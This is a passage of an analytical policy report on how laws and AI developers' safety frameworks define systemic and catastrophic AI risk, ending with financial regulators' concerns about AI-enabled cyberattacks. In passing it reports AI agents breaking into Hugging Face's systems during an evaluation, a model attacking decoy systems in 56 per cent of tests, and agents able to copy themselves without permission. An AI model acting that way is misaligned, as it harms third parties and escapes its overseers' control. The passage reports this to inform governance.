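The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so designation could extend to AI agents built on fairly small models.

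The annex also covers reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This is the nearest thing in the Act to a dependence threshold, a level of reliance at which a model's failure would matter to the whole system. The measure is crude because it counts businesses without regard to what they do with the model, so a model used only by a country's twelve largest banks would not meet it.

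The Commission could still designate the banks' model on other grounds, but how freely is uncertain. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, treats reach as an alternative to high capability. Hacker and colleagues argue, however, that the annex remains tied to a definition of systemic risk that covers only the most advanced models. If they are right, the Commission might have trouble defending the designation of a widely used model with mediocre capabilities.

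### Four named risks

Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers guidance on how to do this, and the law presumes that developers who sign and follow it are complying with the parts of the Act it covers. As Hacker and colleagues describe it, the Code specifies four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
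- loss of control over an AI system
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people.

The list was a compromise between negotiators who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal attention to harms such as discrimination. Those harms are already occurring, but their cost to developers is harder to predict. Developers must still consider other risks to health, safety, security, rights and society, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that these will get much attention in practice.

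The Act's preamble emphasizes different risks from the Code. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) takes four categories from the preamble: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, the group of weapons the Code also covers, and harmful bias. Only the weapons appear as a separate item on both lists. A developer working through the Code's four risks would check whether a model could help someone attack a bank or manipulate voters, but those risks don't include the model failing after hundreds of banks have come to depend on it.

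The Code partly accounts for how harm spreads, listing reach, speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the features that can make a risk systemic. But a developer has limited information about these features. It can test a model's hacking ability in its own laboratory, whereas the effect of an outage depends on backups and contracts at companies the developer may never have dealt with.

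### Amendment and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes. The Commission's edition of the Act, which marks amended passages, shows none in Article 51. The definition of systemic risk kept its wording.

The larger change in 2026 came on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

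The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). We may learn more about how the Commission interprets systemic risk from these inquiries than from the definition.

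### American laws on catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the EU threshold but not California's.

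All developers of frontier models must publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue test reflects what a company can afford, since low revenue doesn't make a developer's models any safer.

New York eventually adopted almost the same rules. Its original bill, the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It would have barred developers from releasing a model they found to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarises as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in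 damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. Later amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027, bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, relies on publication and reporting instead of the ban.

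Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to commission an audit every year from 2028. The law's thresholds are the same as California's.

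| Law | Compute threshold | Financial threshold | Harm that the law defines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | None | Significant impact on the EU market, including through effects on society as a whole |
| California, New York (as amended) and Illinois | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the fullest duties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
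| New York's original bill | 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | 100 serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words. A frontier model must contribute materially to the deaths, injuries or losses, which must arise from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

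Much of what might destabilise an institution falls outside this definition. Forty frauds the size of the one at Arup would together cost more than $1 billion, but they would not qualify because they would be separate incidents. A cyberattack in which a person closely directed the model would apparently not qualify either, because the clause on cyberattacks applies only when meaningful human oversight is absent. Forged recordings that convinced half a country that an election was fraudulent could severely damage democracy without anyone dying or losing property.

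### How large is a billion dollars?

The United States produces about $31 trillion worth of goods and services a year, so $1 billion is about 0.003 per cent of annual output:

$1 billion ÷ $31,000 billion ≈ 0.00003

A threshold of $1 billion would be far too low if it were meant to mark where harm becomes systemic. The American economy produces that much in about 17 minutes. By one estimate, the CrowdStrike outage cost more than five times as much, and the financial system absorbed the loss.

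The $1 billion figure is easier to defend as a threshold for disaster than as one for systemic harm. A loss of that size can ruin a city or a large company, and a law limited to risks that could damage the national economy would ignore many events worth preventing. But whether harm is systemic depends on whether a system stops doing its job, not on how much money is lost.

All three state laws also exclude falls in share value from the $1 billion threshold. A $1 trillion fall in share prices caused by automated traders would therefore not count as property loss. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since one company's shares can lose a billion dollars on a disappointing forecast. It also fits the definition from finance, under which a fall in share prices is not systemic if financial services continue. But the state laws include no separate test of whether those services have stopped. Of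 the four laws, only the EU's refers to effects on society as a whole, and it sets no figure for them.

### Is a line on the model worth having?

Hacker and colleagues object that the EU definition ties systemic risk to a few powerful models and misses the harm that many ordinary ones can do. They cite image generators well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures, and older AI in banks that fails repeatedly because the surrounding software is badly maintained. Twelve lenders could all rely on the same model, and it would still fall below the compute threshold if it was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

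The threshold also moves because it depends on a comparison with the most advanced models. An older model may lose its classification when a developer releases a better one, even though thousands of companies may still be using it in the same way, and more of them than when it was new. The Commission explains that the covered models may change as society adapts. This is reasonable where people have adapted, for example by repairing the software flaws that a model can find, but the release of a better model doesn't by itself make anyone safer from the old one.

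The case for a numerical threshold is mostly practical. Training a large model takes a great deal of planning, so a developer can estimate the computation in advance and know which rules will apply. Nobody can know before release how many banks will build on the model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with a preference for ones that are simple, establish early who is covered, and let outsiders check. A computation threshold is simple and establishes coverage early, and outsiders can check it reasonably well. A number is also more useful when the legal definition is vague. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act has made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. Developers can at least plan around the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

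A threshold also spares small companies and lets regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. Hacker and colleagues accept these as good reasons to limit who must comply. They propose defining systemic risk broadly, then stating separately which models carry the extra duties and admitting that the limit is a practical choice. That seems right, and California's legislature came close to it when it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

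The amount of computation used to train a model works better as a threshold for some risks than for others. The risk that a model helps someone design a weapon or break into a well-defended network plausibly depends on how capable the model is, and training computation is a rough guide to that. The risk that many institutions fail together depends much more on who uses the model and whether they have an alternative. Financial regulators address this risk through separate rules on critical third parties.

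Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures, including a limit on risk or capability, set by a third party, at which development or deployment would have to stop. Between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that such a limit would reduce systemic risk, depending on the kind of risk. For sharing reports of incidents and security threats, the range was 70 to 91 per cent. Few respondents worked in industry, and the researchers assumed that competent regulators would oversee the measures, so the results are weak evidence of how well such limits would work in practice.

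None of the four laws sets a capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The state laws leave large developers to define and publish their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that ignores its published plan can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

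## Which capability levels do AI developers treat as thresholds?

AI developers describe their capability thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. They differ on cyberattacks and manipulation, and none has a threshold for a market crash or a loss of trust in banks.

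### From a harm to a safeguard

A developer starts with a harm and works backwards to the ability that would enable it. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the smallest set of abilities the model would need, which they call a critical capability level. Suppose the harm is an attack that shuts down a payment system. Criminals can already write convincing emails to bank staff, so a model that writes them adds little risk. If criminals lack the skill to find unknown flaws in well-protected software, the level should describe that skill.

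The developer then tests for the ability. Because a model may improve between full rounds of testing, Google DeepMind also sets an earlier "alert threshold". In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the capability level itself.

These tests are better at ruling an ability out than at confirming it. A model that fails easy versions of a task probably can't do the hard one, but a high score may only mean that its training data included similar questions. Even a low score can mislead, because users may later find ways to get better results from the same model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and EU rules, therefore treats test results as a lower bound. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not show that the model hadn't.

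Reaching a capability threshold triggers safeguards. Some protect the model from theft, and others limit what users can do with it, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring accounts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. A developer can still release a model that has reached a threshold if it judges that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

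xAI, the developer of Grok, took a different approach in its 2025 framework. It set limits on how a finished model behaves, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 requests for prohibited help. That measures the safeguards directly, but it reveals little about what an attacker could do after getting around them.

### How much harm do the levels track?

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI was still applying that framework in September 2026, but for legal purposes it now also uses the lower figures in California's law of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

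A loss of $300 billion would be about 1 per cent of America's annual output, so OpenAI's figure is much closer than California's to the size of a national economic shock. But both thresholds measure only casualties and dollars, not whether a system has stopped performing its function.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to the idea of systemic harm. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately avoids the legal definitions, and neither it nor Google DeepMind gives a figure for how severe the harm must be.

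### The levels compared

The table summarises the main levels. OpenAI's legal framework describes its second and third tiers for cyberattacks and weapons in much the same terms as its High and Critical levels.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | **High:** automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | No level | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
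| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. **Critical:** lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | Helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential; or replaces scarce specialists in developing new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
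| Manipulation | No level | No level | Exploratory level: changes beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings |
| Automated AI research | **High:** equals giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Replaces the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; or can replace any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost |

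OpenAI's levels for cyberattacks are the most specific, because a tester can check whether a model found a previously unknown flaw and whether the resulting attack worked. Google DeepMind's level describes a result to avoid, and the company's staff decide which abilities would produce it. Anthropic has no level for cyberattacks, but in April 2026 it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Financial authorities also responded to that model.

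Whether a model reaches a weapons threshold depends heavily on what the developer compares it with. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An old, fixed baseline prevents a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. If each of five releases made an attacker 10 per cent more effective than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make the attacker about 61 per cent more effective (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

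Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers only those with consequences that could match or exceed those of COVID-19. To reach it, a model would have to let a well-funded team do work that otherwise requires one of a few hundred leading specialists. In 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

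Developers track automated AI research because it could bring the other dangerous abilities sooner, leaving institutions such as banks and courts less time to prepare. Anthropic's test for doubled progress requires two years of normal gains in one year. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also make training three times as efficient, a year's gains are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubled progress would then be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the speed-up.

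Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. The concern is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, but says it may eventually apply to AI in government. A model could therefore cross the threshold without becoming more capable if an institution gave it more access. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to setting a threshold for dependence on AI, although it covers only sabotage and not ordinary outages or errors.

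### Is persuasion a capability worth tracking?

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes its Critical level, at which a model could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

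OpenAI brought election interference back into its documents in 2026, listing it under "harmful manipulation" in its legal framework. But it set no capability threshold for it. The company argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence campaigns than testing before release.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It reasons that people could misuse a highly manipulative model in ways that cause large-scale harm, and says its early research suggests manipulation is among the areas where severe risks are most likely. It also calls research on the subject "nascent" and warns that the level may change substantially.

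Google DeepMind expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it sees reason to avoid costly protection against model theft. OpenAI also looks to society for much of the response, but concludes that persuasion does not belong in its framework.

Mowshowitz objects that no social response could cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into anything, and that a developer should track a danger long before it becomes a problem. This is a good argument for continuing to test. OpenAI is probably right that no laboratory test can predict the effect of an influence campaign, which depends on audiences, fake accounts and social media platforms. But a developer can test how far a model changes people's minds in conversation, as researchers have done. Monitoring also stops working when people can download a model and run it on their own computers. Keeping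 the category would have committed OpenAI to testing and still let it rely mainly on monitoring.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

The most detailed public example of a model reaching a level is Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had treated some models as High in cyberattack ability since February, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it compared with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, stated that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training.

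On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the level. It had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it also used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

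Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are stronger evidence than a benchmark score, since a model can't produce a working attack on an unknown flaw by memorising an answer. They also concern browsers and operating systems, where one flaw can expose thousands of institutions. The tests did not show whether an attacker could use Astra to stop a bank's payments.

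OpenAI was also dealing with a failure of control at the time. During an earlier evaluation of hacking ability, agents running on a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It later built a test with decoy targets, in which a model could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while Astra never did.

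On a set of requests designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of producing at least one success:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as scanning conversations automatically and having staff investigate suspicious accounts. The calculation still shows why refusals alone would not be enough.

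OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned wider access for defenders later. But the model's safety report (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The Critical level led OpenAI to delay the release by weeks and add safeguards, but the company still released the model.

A year earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had taken similar precautions against biological weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic has promised to keep protections at least as strong.

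### The missing levels

None of the three companies sets a capability threshold for market instability, large-scale fraud or damage to public institutions. Meta's 2025 framework partly covered fraud. The outcomes it was meant to prevent included widespread economic damage to people or companies from large-scale scams.

OpenAI gives the clearest reasons for leaving capabilities out. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

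The missing risks would probably fail these criteria, which suit a single disastrous attack much better than damage that accumulates over years. Fraud is severe in total, but it was already common before AI. A market crash might come from many traders using similar models, so a test of one model would not measure that risk. If AI-written claims slowly caused courts to fall behind, the harm would not be immediate and could still be remedied.

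Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it deals with other concerns through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind also has safety practices outside its framework and says it continues to look for more areas of severe risk. These are reasonable ways to divide the work inside a company. Unlike a capability threshold, however, a usage rule against something like fraud does not commit a developer to act when a new model makes it much easier.

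### Who decides, and can they change their minds?

Critics have complained about vague wording since the frameworks first appeared. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version an improvement, but objected that OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document was not much of a commitment. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve subjective judgement because the science is still developing. Anthropic found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe.

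Much then depends on who judges the argument, which is usually the company itself. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic requires an outside review only if the assessment covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and its public version omits important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review.

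Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. This should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook bad results, but it does not give the assessors the power to block a release.

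Developers have also changed their thresholds and promises as their models improved. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that general commitment in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control.

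Some thresholds have changed with experience. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it concluded that the level it had set did not justify them. In July 2026, it revised its threshold for automated research because the old wording did not make clear what would happen if AI greatly sped up research while other obstacles slowed it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold.

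On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change well before it needed to meet the standard. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes, so outsiders can see when they were made.

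OpenAI faced the same difficulty with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as one of its models approached the highest level for cyberattacks. Revising a framework at that point is reasonable, because a level written in 2025 offers little guidance for models well beyond it, but this is also when a company has the most to gain from looser rules.

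Competition can also weaken these thresholds. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already available. Suppose the first such model raises the annual chance of a major attack from 1 to 5 per cent, and four rivals then release equally capable models, each adding only 0.2 percentage points because attackers already have what they need. Each rival can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, but the chance is now 5.8 per cent, and withdrawing any one of the five models would barely reduce it. If Anthropic relies on this kind of argument, it has to analyse the overall risk from the industry, and its board must approve the decision. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers have to show that their models are safe, and whether their arguments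 are good enough.

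## Can AI-enabled cyberattacks disable the financial system?

Between April and November 2026, financial authorities repeatedly said that a new generation of AI models had raised the risk of systemic harm from cyberattacks. They have not said this about any other route to systemic harm. No AI-enabled attack has yet caused a systemic event in finance, so the warnings are based on laboratory tests and on reasoning about the software and suppliers that banks share.

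### The warnings of 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but, under a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software first.

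On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that officials had arranged the meeting at short notice and that regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important. Some people familiar with the meeting said Powell's presence showed that the concern was systemic risk rather than the administration's separate quarrel with Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes a calmer account from White House adviser Kevin Hassett, who said the bankers were already in town and the two officials wanted to make sure they knew about the risks.

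On 7 May, the IMF argued in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) that the danger increasingly lay in "correlated failures" among institutions that share software and services. It thought extreme losses from an attack could leave banks short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) rated systemic cyber risk as "elevated" in March. Its board raised the rating to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It also issued a formal warning, which it does only for significant systemic risks. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) says that systemic cyber risk could increase permanently and that there is not yet a fully effective way to reduce it. The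 European Central Bank told the largest euro-area banks to draw up plans by 31 October.

On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) described this risk as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system. The FSB's press release (Financial Stability Board, 2026) makes a narrower claim, that cyberattack is the most immediate concern about frontier AI. Bailey was also worried about heavily indebted investors and stretched asset prices.

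In November, the Bank of England announced that its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption would include a scenario involving frontier AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) also reports a survey by the Bank and the FCA in which 88 per cent of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

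These warnings are not independent. Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England, and the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) repeats the Bank's phrase about the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. The Bank cites the IMF, and both the Bank and the ESRB rely on the same British laboratory tests. The authorities' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings would be, and their case depends heavily on what those tests found.

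### Has anyone shown the capability?

The tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to the ESRB, models from late 2025 completed 34 per cent of the steps on average, or about 11. The newest models in spring 2026 could complete all 32 on the same budget.

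The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* adds that recent models completed both of AISI's harder simulated networks. No earlier model had completed either. In a separate puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked out how an unfamiliar program functions in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needed about 12 hours.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year:

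2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. That could be a new trend or a single jump, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* points out. The longest task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours, so the set will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

The simulated networks were small and undefended. A real bank has staff and software that look for intruders and shut them out, so an attacker who sets off an alarm partway through may never finish. The Bank concludes that the tests do not show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended target without being noticed. It finds some indirect support in work by METR, which judged in May that the leading AI companies' internal agents could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission but could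 not do so robustly. That is a different skill from breaking into a bank, although both require an agent to work for a long time without being caught.

The ESRB uses stronger language than the Bank. Its warning describes frontier models as able to carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems". A footnote in its accompanying analysis explains that this means people can build agents into a process that then runs without them, not that the whole attack is autonomous. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) likewise emphasises how much depends on the people who direct the models and check their results.

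Much of the early evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in its model looking powerful. In June, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding flaws separately from turning them into working attacks. It found a large and real jump in the second skill, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5.

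It was much less clear whether Mythos had become better at finding flaws. The companies in Project Glasswing reported many more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more on the search. If a company spends ten times as much and finds ten times as many flaws, the increase doesn't show whether its new model is better than its old one.

OpenAI's later tests of Astra answered part of the objection about weak targets, but not the one about missing defenders.

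### Can too many discoveries cause an outage?

The authorities also fear harm that requires no attacker. Software companies and banks have to repair the flaws that AI finds, and each change to a working system may go wrong. In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), Bailey told the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the number of flaws could become a source of systemic risk even if nobody misused the models.

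The number of software flaws being found has risen. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and many banks use. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually discloses fewer than five flaws a month in its own products. In May it disclosed 26, most of which AI had found.

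Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of its 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, or about 7 per cent, to the people who maintain the software. The rest may include false alarms, so the larger number overstates how many flaws are known, but somebody still has to check them. Epoch AI questions whether the model or the spending produced the discoveries, but the repair teams face the same list either way.

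Checking is only the start. A bank then has to judge how serious the flaw is, work out which of its systems contain it, assign a team, and write or obtain a repair, test it and install it. Suppose that researchers find 100 flaws a week in the software a bank uses, and its staff can fix 120. The backlog stays near zero. If AI raises discoveries to 500 a week and helps the staff to fix 200, the backlog grows by

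500 − 200 = 300 flaws a week.

After 20 weeks it stands at 6,000, although the staff are working faster than ever.

The surge might be temporary, since old programs contain a limited number of flaws and each repair permanently removes one. If discoveries drop back to 100 a week after those 20 weeks while staff continue to fix 200, the backlog shrinks by 100 a week and the bank needs another 60 weeks to clear it. AI could also help programmers avoid flaws in new software, as the IMF hopes. The Bank of England nonetheless tells firms to plan for a lasting increase.

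A large backlog is not dangerous if the flaws in it are trivial. If only 50 of the 500 flaws discovered each week are critical, a team that can fix 200 a week can fix all of those first. If 250 are critical, it falls behind by 50 critical flaws a week even if it ignores everything else. The ESRB warns specifically about too many critical flaws arriving in a short time. A bank would then have to choose between leaving some of them open and testing its repairs less.

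More repairs and less testing lead to more outages. Suppose one repair in 1,000 takes down an important service. A bank that makes 100 repairs a week will have an outage every ten weeks on average. At 500 repairs a week it will have one every two weeks, and if hurried testing doubles the failure rate, one every week. Delaying repairs has also become riskier. Researchers usually give a software company up to 90 days to repair a serious flaw before they make it public, but the ESRB warns that a bank may then have only hours to install the repair. UK Finance (2026), an industry body for British banks, expects faster repair cycles to wear out staff and strain testing.

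The argument explains convincingly why outages will become more common, but it is less convincing about systemic harm, because a weekly outage at one bank is still local. For the harm to be systemic, many institutions would have to install the same bad repair at once or have separate outages on the same day. The CrowdStrike failure was an extreme case of a shared bad repair, and the financial system absorbed it. A second failure on that scale would be harder to absorb if it came before institutions had recovered from the first, and a permanently faster pace of repairs makes such an overlap more likely.

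### How would the harm spread?

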